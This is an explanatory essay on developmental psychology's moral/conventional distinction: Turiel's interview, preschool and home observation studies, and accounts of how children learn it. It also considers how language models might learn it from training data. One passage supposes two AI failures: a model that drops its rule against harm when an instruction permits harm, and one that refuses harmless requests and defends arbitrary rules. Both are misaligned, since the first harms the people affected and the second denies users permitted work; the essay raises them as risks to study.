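# Teaching language models to tell moral rules from social conventions

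## The distinction between moral rules and conventions, and the test for it

A four-year-old will usually say that it is wrong to push another child off a swing and wrong to come to school in pajamas. Most people, though, think the two acts are wrong in different ways. Pushing hurts somebody even at a school with no rule against it, while wearing pajamas is wrong only because a dress code forbids it. Psychologists and philosophers call this the moral/conventional distinction. A moral rule concerns harm, fairness or rights, and people take it to hold even where an authority or local custom permits breaking it. A conventional rule, such as a dress code or a form of address, coordinates a group and binds only where and while the group or its authority keeps it.

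In the 1970s, the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing whether children distinguish moral rules from social conventions. Turiel and several students and colleagues, including Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen, argue that children form separate concepts of morality and convention from different kinds of social experience, an account called social domain theory. The distinction now matters for language models too, because developers train them to follow both kinds of rules and want them to keep following a rule against harm even when an instruction permits harm. It is an open question whether training on machine-written interactions, in which one party hurts another and the other reacts, could teach a model to do this.

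### The interview, question by question

Turiel devised an interview to tell which kind of judgment a child was making. Researchers now call it the moral/conventional task. The interviewer tells a short story about a breach that children would know from their own lives, then asks a series of questions about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* illustrates these questions with the push off the swing, and the same questions can be asked about the pajamas.

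The interviewer first asks whether each act is wrong. The child says yes to both the push and the pajamas, which establishes that there is a judgment to classify but doesn't distinguish the two acts. The interviewer then asks whether each act would be all right if the school had no rule about it. The typical child says that pajamas would be all right but pushing would not. The child gives the same answers when asked to suppose that the teacher or the principal said the act was fine. Social domain theorists call the answer about pushing authority independence, meaning that the child judges the act wrong even if the relevant authority permits it. Next, the interviewer asks about a school in another town or country, or about another time. The child expects the push to be wrong there as well, but accepts pajamas in a school that allows them. Last, the interviewer asks why each act is wrong. The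 child says the push is wrong because the other child could get hurt, and the pajamas are wrong because there is a rule.

Researchers classify a child's judgment as moral or conventional by the answers about authority and about other places and times, which are called criterion judgments. If the child says an act is wrong even where an authority permits it, and wrong elsewhere too, the researcher records a moral judgment. If the child calls it wrong but says that an authority's permission or a different location would change that, the researcher records a conventional one. Researchers separately code the answer to "why?", called the justification, by whether it appeals to harm, justice or rights, or instead to custom, coordination, the word of an authority or the threat of punishment. Some answers may fit neither category. For example, a child could hold that an act is wrong whatever the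 teacher permits, but only at her own school.

Nucci's *Social Domain Theory* includes an interview with a four-year-old girl about things she had just seen at preschool. One boy had hit another too hard. She said there was a rule against that, but that even without the rule it would not be all right, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." Some children had also been noisy. She said there was a rule about that too, but that without it the noise would be fine, "Because there is no rule." She knew that both acts were against the rules, but only her judgment of the noise depended on there being a rule.

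Studies word the test differently, and the versions are not equivalent. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, describe a version in which the interviewer probes authority independence by asking whether the act is wrong even if no parent or teacher saw it. That question identifies a child who is only afraid of being found out, but not one who would defer to a teacher's permission. Deference is the bigger worry for a system built to take instructions.

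### Where the criteria come from

Turiel took the criteria from moral philosophy. Since the early 1950s, philosophers had argued about what makes a judgment moral rather than prudential, religious, aesthetic or legal. R. M. Hare proposed that moral rules must be universalizable, by which he meant that their wording contains no names or definite descriptions. Turiel turned this point about language into a claim about how people extend a judgment. Someone who thinks it morally wrong to push this child off this swing should think it wrong for anyone in similar circumstances, anywhere and at any time. This is why the test includes questions about other schools and other times.

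Turiel based the questions about rules and authorities on the idea that moral obligation is categorical, and in a 1983 book he quoted the philosopher Alan Gewirth in support. On Gewirth's view, people cannot escape a moral requirement by appealing to their own desires or opinions, or to the practices of their institutions. A principal's announcement is an institutional practice, so it should not change the child's judgment about the swing if that judgment is a moral one.

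Turiel based his account of convention mostly on the work of John Searle, whose 1969 book *Speech Acts* argued that some rules create the practice they govern, as the rules of chess define checkmate. Turiel held that conventions are local, that people or their leaders can change them, and that they serve to help a group coordinate. A child who sees a school dress code as a convention should accept that students at other schools may dress as they please and that the principal can change the code.

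All of that concerns the form of a judgment. Turiel also claimed that moral judgments have a particular content, which is harm, justice or rights. His reasons for this claim came mainly from developmental psychology. As a constructivist, he thought children work out moral concepts by reflecting on their own experience, while other psychologists thought children inherit them or absorb them from parents. On this view, a child who watches one child hit another can see the effect on the victim and needs no rule to recognize that the act is wrong. Much of the evidence for the theory therefore concerns what children actually see and hear on such occasions.

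Philosophers never agreed on any of these features. Their long list of candidates included supreme importance, a tendency to produce guilt, and the reproach of one's neighbors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel "simply picked a cluster of disputed philosophical proposals" and used them as a test. The test can still be useful if people's answers about the different features consistently go together, but researchers still dispute whether they do beyond schoolyard examples and Western samples.

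### What Turiel was arguing against

The prevailing view in the 1970s was that young children have only one notion of a rule. Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932) accepted that some rules have more reason behind them than others, but held that small children receive them all as commands from outside, and put having a bath before bed on a level with the moon shining at night. In this early morality, Piaget wrote, "Right is to obey the will of the adult." He thought that until seven or eight, children do not separate what is just from what adults prescribe, and choose obedience when it conflicts with equality. They do protest when adults break their own rules, for instance by punishing a child who did nothing wrong, but otherwise they consider whatever adults prescribe fair. Piaget thought children leave this stage by cooperating and quarrelling with equals, and that adult commands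 cannot replace this experience.

Lawrence Kohlberg, who built on Piaget, arranged moral development into six stages on three levels. Kohlberg (1971) wrote in *Stages of Moral Development* that a child at the lowest level responds to the labels "good" and "bad" but interprets them in terms of punishment and reward, or the physical power of whoever sets the rules. At the next level, people respect law and social order. They judge by principles of justice independent of what society expects only at the top level, which they reach in adolescence at the earliest, if at all. Turiel called this a "differentiation" model, in which morality and convention start out as one thing and become distinct late in development.

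Turiel had worked closely with Kohlberg but came to doubt his model because of a puzzle about college students, which he described to Killen in 2010 in *SRCD Oral History Interview*. In the late 1960s, many students told researchers that all morality was relative, and Kohlberg's coding system put them at stage two, along with eleven-year-olds. Turiel, who was teaching such students, found this hard to believe because they were intensely moralistic about the Vietnam War and civil rights. He suspected that they were losing faith in convention while working out new ideas of justice. To check, he asked about conventions and moral matters separately, which Kohlberg's method did not allow, and included some ten-year-olds as the youngest group. The ten-year-olds already treated conventions, but not moral matters, as arbitrary, changeable and dependent on authority. This should not have happened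 if people learn to distinguish the two kinds of rule only in adolescence or later. Turiel went on to test children of five and six.

Kohlberg's dilemmas mixed considerations of law, authority, punishment and welfare in a single story, so a child who struggled to balance them appeared unable to tell them apart. Nucci makes the same criticism, and reads Kohlberg's stages as describing how people of different ages coordinate several kinds of social knowledge at once.

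### The standard result

From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, researchers ran the interview many times with clear-cut cases. The moral breaches included unprovoked hitting, stealing and wrecking someone's property, and the conventional ones included chewing gum in class, talking without raising a hand and calling the teacher by her first name. The answers overwhelmingly matched Turiel's predictions. Children judged the moral breaches wrong regardless of authority and place, usually because somebody got hurt. They judged the conventional breaches wrong only if a rule prohibited them, and talked about rules, order and getting into trouble. Most children systematically distinguished the two kinds of breach by their fourth birthday, and many did so earlier.

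According to Forbes and colleagues, later work found the first signs of the distinction at about three and a firmer distinction by four, though one study that simplified the interview found some separation at two. Children make these judgments about physical harm first, and reach comparable judgments about psychological harm only at five or six. Gasser, Dammert and Murphy (2022), in *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, count more than 100 studies that support an early capacity for moral judgment of this kind. The evidence includes children's behavior as well as their interview answers. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites experiments in which three-year-olds enforced moral rules on everyone but conventional rules only on members of their own group.

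Kelly and colleagues (2007) point out in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* that the moral breaches in the early studies almost always had a clearly harmed victim. The standard result is therefore well supported for hitting and shoving, but much less so for unfairness that causes no physical injury.

The second is a recent study in which the authority question failed to separate the two kinds of rule. Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, showed 62 American four-year-olds short videos of moral breaches, such as hitting and pushing, and conventional ones, such as wearing pajamas to school. The children rated the moral breaches as worse. The researchers then asked 30 of them, about every act they had called bad, whether it would be okay if the teacher said so. The children answered "not okay" for about 70% of the moral breaches and about 64% of the conventional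 ones, a gap too small to count as a difference. An earlier study had found the same at this age. A result from 30 children on a video call does not overturn a hundred studies, and pooled results across the field show that the criterion questions separate the two kinds of rule better than ratings of badness do. But the finding shows that the two measures can disagree. A learner may rate pushing as much worse than wearing pajamas to school without grasping that a teacher's permission can make the pajamas okay but not the pushing.

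### A moral judgment can be mistaken

The task tests what kind of judgment someone makes, not whether their values are good. "Moral" can mean the opposite of "immoral", which praises a judgment, or the opposite of "nonmoral", which only classifies it. The interview uses the second sense, as did the philosophers from whom Turiel borrowed. If a man believes that writing with the left hand is wrong everywhere and for everyone, even where schools encourage it, his criterion judgments are moral in this sense, even though he is mistaken about left-handed people.

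The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social domain theorists, and some of their critics, sometimes show that a judgment is moral rather than conventional and then write as though they had shown it to be true. Anyone who gives the task to a language model can make the same mistake. If a model gives the moral pattern of answers for an act, that shows how it treats the rule, but whether the rule deserves that treatment has to be settled on other grounds.

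### From children to language models

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, developers train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. In fine-tuning, they then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample answers to users' requests. Some training text is now synthetic, which means that a machine wrote it. Synthetic document training uses machine-written texts that resemble ordinary documents and describe values, facts or characters. Synthetic interaction data consists of machine-written or simulated exchanges between parties, including their reactions to each other's acts. A simple example would be a story in which one child shoves another, the shoved child cries and a third child objects.

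To find out what a model has learned from such data, researchers need an out-of-distribution test, which uses situations unlike those in the training data. The swing and pajamas examples are unsuitable because pretraining text includes decades of papers and textbooks that discuss them, usually with the expected answers.

Suppose, though, that two models had not been trained on the examples, and had been trained on the same set of cases about school rules, each a breach of a rule in force. Both answer that pushing is wrong and that wearing pajamas is wrong. Then the principal announces that from Monday pupils may push each other off the swings and wear whatever they like. The first model answers that pajamas are now fine but pushing is still wrong, because it hurts the other child just as much as before. The second answers that both are fine, because the principal has allowed them.

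The first model shows principled generalization. It extends a rule to new cases based on the reason behind the rule, so its verdicts depend on harm or unfairness even when rules and authorities change. The second shows convention-bound generalization. It extends a rule based on the rule's surface features, source or local acceptance, so its verdicts depend on what is prescribed or usual. A third model might still label both acts wrong simply because both were wrong in the examples. That is also convention-bound generalization, since its verdicts follow an old prescription regardless of whether anyone gets hurt.

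| Case | Principled | Convention-bound: follows the current rule | Convention-bound: keeps every old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, forbidden | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Pajamas, forbidden | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Pushing, permitted | wrong | fine | wrong |
| Pajamas, permitted | fine | fine | wrong |

The training cases are all in the top two rows, where the three models agree, so accuracy on such cases cannot distinguish the models. Testing only whether a model still condemns pushing after the principal's announcement would not be enough either, because the third model passes that test and errs only on the pajamas case.

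Real rules often mix morality and convention. Nucci gives the example of a line for movie tickets. Lining up is a convention, and in many countries people don't do it. But where people take turns by lining up, cutting in is unfair to the others. To generalize in a principled way, a model would have to condemn someone who cuts in line in London but not someone who walks up to the counter in a town where nobody lines up, and judge both cases on the same grounds of fairness. It therefore couldn't classify each act as moral or conventional once and for all.

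Mistaking moral rules for conventions, or conventions for moral rules, would cause problems when a language model is in use. Models take instructions from the companies that deploy them and from users, and some of those instructions explicitly permit harm or describe a setting in which no rule forbids it. A model that has learned "do not harm" as a local rule, valid only while an authority upholds it, may drop the rule when it receives such instructions. If a model instead treats every rule as moral, it will refuse harmless requests because they resemble something once forbidden. It will also defend a silly rule, an arbitrary norm that a group enforces although breaking it harms nobody directly, as if somebody's safety depended on it.

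## What children meet in everyday interaction when rules are broken

Turiel held that children build one concept from events like shoving and another from events like dress code violations. If he was right, shoving someone must lead to noticeably different reactions than wearing pajamas against a dress code. In the mid-1970s, Nucci and Turiel went into preschools to see whether the two kinds of breach lead to different reactions.

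### Three- to five-year-olds at preschool

Nucci and Turiel (1976) describe the method and first results in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*. They chose ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California, that differed in class size, the children's social class, and the teachers' training and attitudes. Two investigators spent two 90-minute sessions at each school. One watched for broken rules, dictated a description of each incident into a tape recorder and marked people's responses on a checklist. The other interviewed a child who had seen the same incident, to learn whether the child thought the act was wrong only because a rule forbade it.

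Later, a judge who did not know the hypothesis sorted the descriptions. The judge scored a breach as moral if it led to an injustice, such as an injury, a loss or a broken promise, and as conventional if it disturbed the social order, for instance through a mess, bad manners or jumping rope indoors.

The checklist had separate categories for several responses that most people would call telling a child off. "That hurts" and "That's mine" counted as statements of injury or loss, and "You're getting crumbs all over the floor" counted as a statement about disorder. Stating a rule, threatening a punishment and giving a bare command each had their own category, as did giving a reason about people's needs ("You shouldn't hit because you hurt people") and giving a reason about keeping order.

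At the first four schools, the investigators recorded 98 breaches, 48 moral and 50 conventional. Children responded to about 82% of the moral breaches, and the child who responded was nearly always the victim. Two-thirds of these children responded emotionally, by crying or shouting angry commands. About a third mentioned an injury or a loss, and a third did something physical, such as hitting back. Only adults responded to 46 of the 50 conventional breaches, and in three of the other four, a child copied what an adult had just done.

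Teachers also responded differently to the two kinds of breach. After a moral breach, 54% of their responses included a reason about people's needs, and in 39% they tried to get the victim to tell the other child how it felt. Only 15% were just a command. After a conventional breach, 71% of responses included a command or a request. Teachers stated the rule in 24% of cases and mentioned classroom order in 13%. A child who jumped rope indoors would usually have learned that an adult wanted them to stop, but often not why.

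The teachers reacted about as strongly to conventional breaches as to moral ones. Observers rated the intensity of each response, and the adults averaged 1.42 for moral breaches and 1.45 for conventional ones, so no one could have sorted the rules at these schools by how upset the adults got. Nucci and Turiel give the example of a teacher who told a boy caught drawing on something with a crayon that he would be scrubbing it off with Ajax after school.

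Nucci and Turiel (1978), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, reported on all ten schools. The main contrast held up, with adults starting almost all the responses to conventional breaches and reacting to these differently from moral ones. At the first four schools, children had responded to moral breaches more than twice as often as teachers, partly because the teachers at one of them, a Montessori school, did not respond to moral breaches at all. Over all ten schools, children and adults responded to moral breaches equally often, contrary to Nucci and Turiel's prediction that peers would respond more. A higher rate among peers would have fit Piaget's view that children learn justice mainly from their equals.

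The interviews with child witnesses supported the theory in both reports. The children's view of an event matched the judge's classification in 43 of 46 cases in the early data and in 83% of cases in the full study. These children were sorting real events they had just watched, which is harder than answering questions about a simple story.

But part of the contrast follows from the definitions. The judge called a breach moral because somebody got hurt or lost something, so complaints of being hurt were to be expected. The more informative findings are that teachers took up the victim's complaint and that children left the mess and the noise to the teachers. Even these findings have a second explanation, because most children of three to five already distinguish the two kinds of rule to some degree. A boy may ignore a friend's indoor rope-jumping because he already considers it the teacher's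 business, in which case his silence results from the distinction and can't be how he learned it.

Observations of older children have the same weakness but show that the pattern lasts. Larry Nucci and M. S. Nucci found in 1982 that when a school-aged child did something like throw sand at another, other children explained how the act affected the victim's welfare and rights. Among preschoolers, teachers had often given such reasons.

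### Toddlers and their mothers at home

To learn what children encounter before they can pass the interview, researchers have to observe toddlers. Studies of toddlers' quarrels, including one by Smetana in 1984, found that they already argue about who owns a thing, whose turn it is and who hit whom. In 1989 Smetana reported observations of two- and three-year-olds at home with their mothers and with other children. Moral breaches mostly happened between the children, and the mother intervened by talking about rights, asking the child to consider the other's point of view, pointing out the harm, or just ordering the child to stop. So toddlers often get two responses to the same act, one from the victim and one from an adult who explains the victim's reaction.

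Adults do not always give children a clear message about broken rules. Hildy Ross and colleagues studied mothers who stepped into quarrels over property and found that they did not consistently back the owner against the child holding the toy, because they cared more about restoring peace. Judy Dunn, who recorded everyday talk in families, found that small children openly enjoy breaking rules and sometimes conspire with a sibling to get around them. A toddler may therefore see one breach lead to tears and a lecture, another to a compromise that wrongs the owner, and a third to laughter.

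*Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) provides the most detailed numbers on this age. Audun Dahl, a developmental psychologist, had observers film 26 families in the western United States for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Every child had an older sibling under eight. The mothers carried on as usual while an observer logged each time the mother tried to stop the child from doing something or criticized what the child had done. If a mother's motive was unclear, the observer phoned her afterwards to ask.

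Dahl compared harm to others with two kinds of breach that the earlier studies had left out. Prudential breaches endanger the child, like climbing on a couch or heading for the stairs. Pragmatic breaches cause inconvenience, like spilling food. Mothers intervened 1,861 times across the three kinds, or about ten times an hour, and only 120 of these interventions involved harm to others. The victims were parents, siblings and, in about one case in six, pets.

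Dahl wanted to know how insistent the mothers were, meaning how plainly they conveyed that the child was doing something wrong. Holding a child back or saying "don't hit your brother" counts as insistent, while offering another toy, calling the child "honey" or giving in does not.

| What Dahl measured | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
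| Mother's commands that were direct | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Situations where she tried distraction | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Situations where she softened her response, if the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Situations where she compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Situations where the child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

The gap in physical intervention is small, and fewer than half of the mothers showed it individually, but the gap in softening is large. A toddler who cried over a forbidden cupboard got some comfort about half the time, while a toddler who cried after being told not to bite seldom did. Coders judged that the dangers to the child, which included choking and falls from counters, could have caused worse injuries than the hitting and biting, so the mothers were not simply reacting to the worse danger.

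Dahl suggests this is because a child who falls off a couch feels the pain and may become wary of the couch, while a child who bites somebody does not feel the bite and depends on other people to learn that anything is wrong. Biting is also hard to prevent, because mothers can block the stairs with a gate but can't keep a toddler away from a brother in the same way. Mothers first intervened after the act was complete in 33% of the cases of harm to others, compared with 7% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the inconvenient ones.

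The content of the mothers' explanations varied even more by kind of breach than their insistence did. Mothers gave a reason in 41% of situations, about equally often for each kind of breach. When they gave a reason for not harming others, they mentioned the harm to that person 63% of the time. They almost never gave such reasons for the other two kinds of breach. They cited a general rule, such as "we don't run on the stairs", at similar rates for all three, so children could learn from these statements that there was a rule, but very little about what kind of rule it was. Dahl cautions that infants may not fully understand the differences between these explanations, which is one reason to count how often mothers held children back or gave in, as well as what they said.

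Dahl suggests that when parents comfort a child who must stop, or let the child carry on after all, the child may come to see that sort of rule as negotiable, unlike the rule against hitting. This bears on the interview's question about permission, because a mother who relents over the pots and pans shows that she can change that rule.

Dahl left out conventional breaches, which made up only about 2% of what the observers saw, so the study can't directly compare them with moral ones. Spilling food can resemble a conventional breach, but a mess bothers people even when there is no rule against it. The rarity of conventional breaches fits what Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang found when they questioned mothers whose children were 14 and 24 months old. Early rules mostly concerned safety, property and how to treat other people, and conventions came in as the children got older. If so, toddlers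 have a good deal of experience with biting and its consequences before anyone cares much about their table manners. The mothers gave moral reasons for rules about treating people, prudential reasons for rules about safety and property, and reasons of custom or psychology for conventions.

How angry adults get is a poor guide to the kind of rule broken at home too, at least over the whole of childhood. Mothers of infants report and show more anger about harm to others than about danger or mess, and infants associate a firm tone of voice with moral breaches more than with other kinds. But Chilamkurti and Milner found in 1993 that mothers of six- to ten-year-olds tended to explain moral breaches and to yell and threaten over conventional ones. Together with the preschool teachers, who were about equally cross over both kinds, this suggests that a learner who relied on the strength of the reaction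 would get different answers at different ages. The content of the reaction is more consistent, because at every age studied people talk about the victim when there is one.

### How children respond to breaches they see

Children's behavior can also show that they grasp the difference, and some of the relevant sensitivity appears very early. Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt (2014), in *The emergence of human prosociality*, review evidence that newborns cry when they hear another infant crying, but not when they hear an equally loud noise or a recording of their own cries. A victim's distress therefore affects babies long before they understand rules. Jensen and colleagues add that this contagion is not yet concern for others, because a baby may treat the distress as her own and only want it to stop.

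In a common kind of experiment, a puppet does something wrong in front of a child, and the researchers record whether the child objects without being asked. Summarizing these experiments in *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, Fedra and Schmidt (2018) report that children from around three protest both when the puppet harms someone or violates someone's rights and when it breaks the agreed rules of a simple game, so protest alone doesn't distinguish moral rules from conventions.

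*Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites an experiment in which three-year-olds objected when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one. This fits their protests over games. Someone who is playing has to play properly but may also decline to play, whereas nobody can escape the rule against wrecking a friend's tower by announcing that they aren't taking part. Three-year-olds also hold outsiders to moral rules but hold only their own group to conventions, which follows the same logic because outsiders never joined in the group's conventions. In both cases the children treat a moral rule as inescapable, much as Gewirth did.

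Not every experiment finds the difference so early. *Young children’s behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* (2016) compared three- and five-year-olds who were either victims of a breach or unaffected onlookers. Most children intervened in either role. The five-year-olds told on the moral offender much more than on the conventional one and were more upset by the moral breach, while the three-year-olds reacted to the two in fairly similar ways. The task may have been too hard for the younger children, or their behavior may still be unsettled at that age. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* found that between the ages of two and a half and three and a half, children increasingly distinguish the two kinds of norm and their moral judgments become more stable.

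Fedra and Schmidt describe an experiment in which four-year-olds, and to some extent three-year-olds, protested more at a moral breach when the offender had acted freely than when circumstances had forced the offender to act. For conventional breaches, the children tended to give more weight to the outcome.

Fedra and Schmidt's first experiment kept the mistake the same and changed only its consequences. For instance, a toy elephant looked at a spoon and called it a cat. In one version, the experimenter had warned that any mistake would make a toy owl lose its beloved gems. In the other, a mistake would only mean putting away a ball of paper. The 24 children, mostly around five, rated the false statement as worse when the owl stood to lose its gems, at 3.29 against 2.54 on a scale where 4 meant "very bad". The difference is in the direction social domain theory would predict, but only eight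 of the 24 children rated the harmful mistake as worse than the harmless one, and five of those eight gave the consequences as their reason.

*Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal* used a similar method to test whether the two kinds of breach feel different to children, without relying on what they say. The researchers tested 32 three-year-olds, 34 four-year-olds and 64 undergraduates. Each watched videos of two women drawing or modeling with clay, which ended with one woman reaching over and starting to destroy the piece in front of the other. The ending was the same for everyone, and only the rule announced beforehand differed. Half of the participants had heard that each piece belonged to the woman who made it and that only she could destroy it, which made the act a moral breach. The other half had heard that the pieces belonged to nobody, but that players had to tear drawings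 with a ruler and squash clay with a block, so the woman broke a convention by using her hands.

An eye tracker recorded where participants looked and how wide their pupils opened, a sign of internal arousal. In all three age groups, the pupils responded differently to the two breaches. Participants also looked longer at the second woman when she was a victim than when she was a bystander, and the more they attended to her, the more their pupils responded. Her face showed no expression, so participants could not have read distress from it. By the age of three, children apparently need to know only whose drawing it is to respond differently to the two breaches.

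The pupil measurements have a flaw that the gaze measurements don't. The researchers had planned to compare the same moment of the film in both groups, but ended up comparing the moments when the breach first became clear in each version, which were twelve seconds apart. Some of the difference in arousal could come from this difference in timing. The study also shows only that arousal and the distinction occur together at age three. The children might distinguish the acts because one act upsets them, or they might get upset because they have already worked out that one of the women is being wronged.

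### Whether children learn from these differences

These observations and experiments describe what a child could notice, or does notice by a certain age. Few studies connect a child's experience to what the child later understands, which is necessary to show that noticing these things leads children to distinguish moral rules from conventions.

Smetana and colleagues found that mothers who justified rules by pointing to harm rated the rules differently, and that mothers' reasons helped to predict how well their children complied. In Dahl's study, toddlers complied most quickly when their mothers were stopping them from hurting someone, even when the mothers did not use force. They also protested less about this than about being kept from making a mess. Toddlers seem to register that some prohibitions are more serious than others. But a toddler who stops biting because he has learned that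 his mother never gives in on it may not yet know whether biting would be all right if she allowed it.

*Caregivers' Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development* used mothers' reports of everyday moral breaches by children aged one to four and a half, and related the mothers' reactions to the children's later behavior. Mothers' reasoning with the child predicted later aggressive and helpful behavior, while physical interventions and reprimands predicted later distress and anger. Following children over time improves on a single visit, but it can't rule out that some children heard more reasoning because they were easier to reason with from the start. The results also don't show whether children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, since a child can behave well without doing so.

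Studies of older children suggest that it matters whether they find an explanation fair. Patrick and Gibbs (2012) studied induction, in which a parent points out how the child's behavior affected someone else. Adolescents who thought their parents used induction fairly and appropriately also described being moral as a larger part of who they were. Ross drew a similar conclusion from the property quarrels. Because mothers were so inconsistent about who owned what, she argued, children could not simply be adopting their mothers' principles, and must be forming ideas about rights from their own disputes and the parts of their mothers' messages that they found fair. This is plausible, but nobody observed the children forming ideas this way.

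There is much more research on parents and conscience, but it is of limited help here. Its standard laboratory tests check whether a child leaves an attractive toy alone when told to, tidies up on request, or keeps to the rules of a game when no one is watching. Grazyna Kochanska, who ran many of these studies, has acknowledged with colleagues that most of the tests involve conventions. A child could pass them all by doing whatever the current rule requires, so the results can't show which kinds of parenting help children see why hitting is different from breaking a convention.

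Most of the children in these studies grew up in the United States, many with highly educated parents, and adults elsewhere do not always correct small children so readily. Dahl cites the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit families and rarely saw them explicitly correct a very young child. If children there separate moral rules from conventions at the usual age, a mother's insistence can't be essential to learning the distinction, and children would have to learn more of it from the victim's reaction.

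Dahl proposes testing, within one community, whether insistence and explanation help children to form the distinction. If they do, children whose parents respond very differently to biting and to spilling should distinguish the two kinds of rule earlier than children whose parents respond to both in much the same way. Twenty-six families were too few to check this, and a test would also need more frequent visits, continuing into the children's third and fourth years. Even then, parents and children would share genes, a household and a history of quarrels, any of which might explain the result. An experimenter can avoid this problem by inventing an act that no child has seen before and deciding what happens after it.

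## How a learner gets from interaction to the distinction

In a 1985 experiment, Smetana described breaches of rules to preschoolers. She named the breaches with nonsense words, so the children could not have heard anyone condemn them, and described only their features. For example, a child might hear that one boy "mibbed" a girl, who then cried, and that another boy "dooked" at snack time, which his teacher doesn't allow. The child can still say whether each act would be all right if the teacher permitted it. Smetana found that children could judge such breaches from the described features alone, so their judgments don't depend on having learned a list of bad acts.

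By that age, though, the children had been through years of quarrels and scoldings, so the experiment shows that they use the features but not how they came to use them. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed four main explanations, which disagree about how much a child must start with to learn from an interaction.

### Reasoning from the victim's pain

Turiel's own explanation is that children work out the distinction themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an example from his 1983 book, in which a nursery-school child wants a swing that another child is using, pushes him off and hits him. A girl watching sees that the victim is in pain and notices why the other child attacked him. She knows from experience that pain is unpleasant and connects this with what the victim must be feeling. She also considers whether wanting the swing was a good enough reason for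 the attack. Then she imagines the same scene without the attack, thinks it better because nobody gets hurt, and concludes that people shouldn't hit each other. Turiel adds that the lesson is more vivid if she is the victim herself.

Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011), in *When sentimental rules collide*, describe the imagining step as a test that a child can apply to any breach. The child imagines the act undone and asks whether other people are worse off with it or without it. Undoing the push spares somebody a fall, but undoing the pajamas leaves nobody better off unless wearing them breaks a school rule.

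The test also suggests why a teacher's permission should make no difference to the push. The victim falls just as hard if the teacher has allowed it, so the comparison comes out the same. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that this isn't peculiar to morality. Most concepts apply because of underlying facts, and nobody can change whether they apply just by saying so. A teacher can't make a heavy box light by announcing that it is light. If a child thinks that pushing is wrong because of the pain it causes, she already has a reason to ignore the teacher's permission and doesn't need a separate lesson in authority independence.

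People's moral verdicts can change when their assumptions about harm change, which is evidence for this account. Some Hindus in Orissa, India, condemn a son who eats chicken soon after his father's death, and believe that the meal keeps the father's soul from salvation. Royzman and colleagues cite fieldwork by Madden (1992) with Hindu priests, some of whom were willing to suppose that the acts of the living don't affect the souls of the dead. Those priests tended to say that such acts would then no longer be wrong. Turiel's account predicts this, because undoing the meal would then help no one.

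Imagining a rule away and judging the act afresh apparently takes some effort. In 2014, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin gave adults a test of whether people stop to check their first intuition. Those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. The four-year-olds in the study by Yucel and colleagues may have had trouble with the same step. They mostly still judged things like wearing pajamas to be wrong when the teacher allowed them.

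But both findings come from people who had long since formed their moral concepts, and critics see many gaps in the account of how children form them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks how the girl by the swing knows which motives are good enough, and why she prefers the version in which the victim is unharmed. It also points out that "people ought not to hit each other" does not follow logically from "it would be better if he were not hurt". She needs a further premise or a non-deductive inference, and Turiel does not say what it is or where she got it.

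The missing premise matters because many events pass the undoing test without being wrong. A girl who wins a race may leave a slower friend in tears. The friend would have been happier if she had lost on purpose, but few people would say she was wrong to win. To tell this case from the push, a child has to know something about fair competition, which is part of what the account was supposed to explain. A language model also has no fall of its own to remember, so it would have to get the premise that pain is bad from what people have written.

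### Learned rules backed by feeling

The philosopher Shaun Nichols gives reasoning a much smaller role in *Norms with feeling* (2002). He thinks children pick up most rules from parents and other people around them, and that they learn "don't hit" in much the same way as "don't wear pajamas to school". In his account, the difference comes from emotion, because the thought of a crying victim upsets people whether or not there is a rule about it, unlike the thought of pajamas in a classroom. People treat a rule as more serious and less dependent on authority when it forbids something they already find upsetting. Nichols points out that children don't understand guilt until about seven, years after they can pass the moral/conventional task, so the emotion would have to be fairly simple.

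If this is right, people should give the moral pattern of answers about any rule backed by strong feeling, even one that protects nobody from harm. Nichols tested this by having participants read about disgusting breaches as well as ordinary moral and conventional ones. In one story, a man at a dinner party spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Nichols asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink.

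Participants judged the disgusting breaches much like hitting and unlike the ordinary conventional breaches. They explained their judgments by saying how disgusting the act was, not by mentioning harm. In a second experiment, Nichols also used a questionnaire to measure how easily each participant was disgusted. Those who were more easily disgusted rated acts like Bill's as more serious and were less likely to say that the hosts' permission would make such acts all right.

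An unpublished result also fits this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported at a conference in 2002 that they had matched conventional and moral breaches for how serious children thought them. The children then no longer distinguished the two kinds by whether the wrong depended on a rule, or by the reasons they gave. Children in the standard studies may be responding partly to how bad an act seems, and strong feeling can make an act seem bad. However, this is a conference paper, and seriousness is not the same as emotion.

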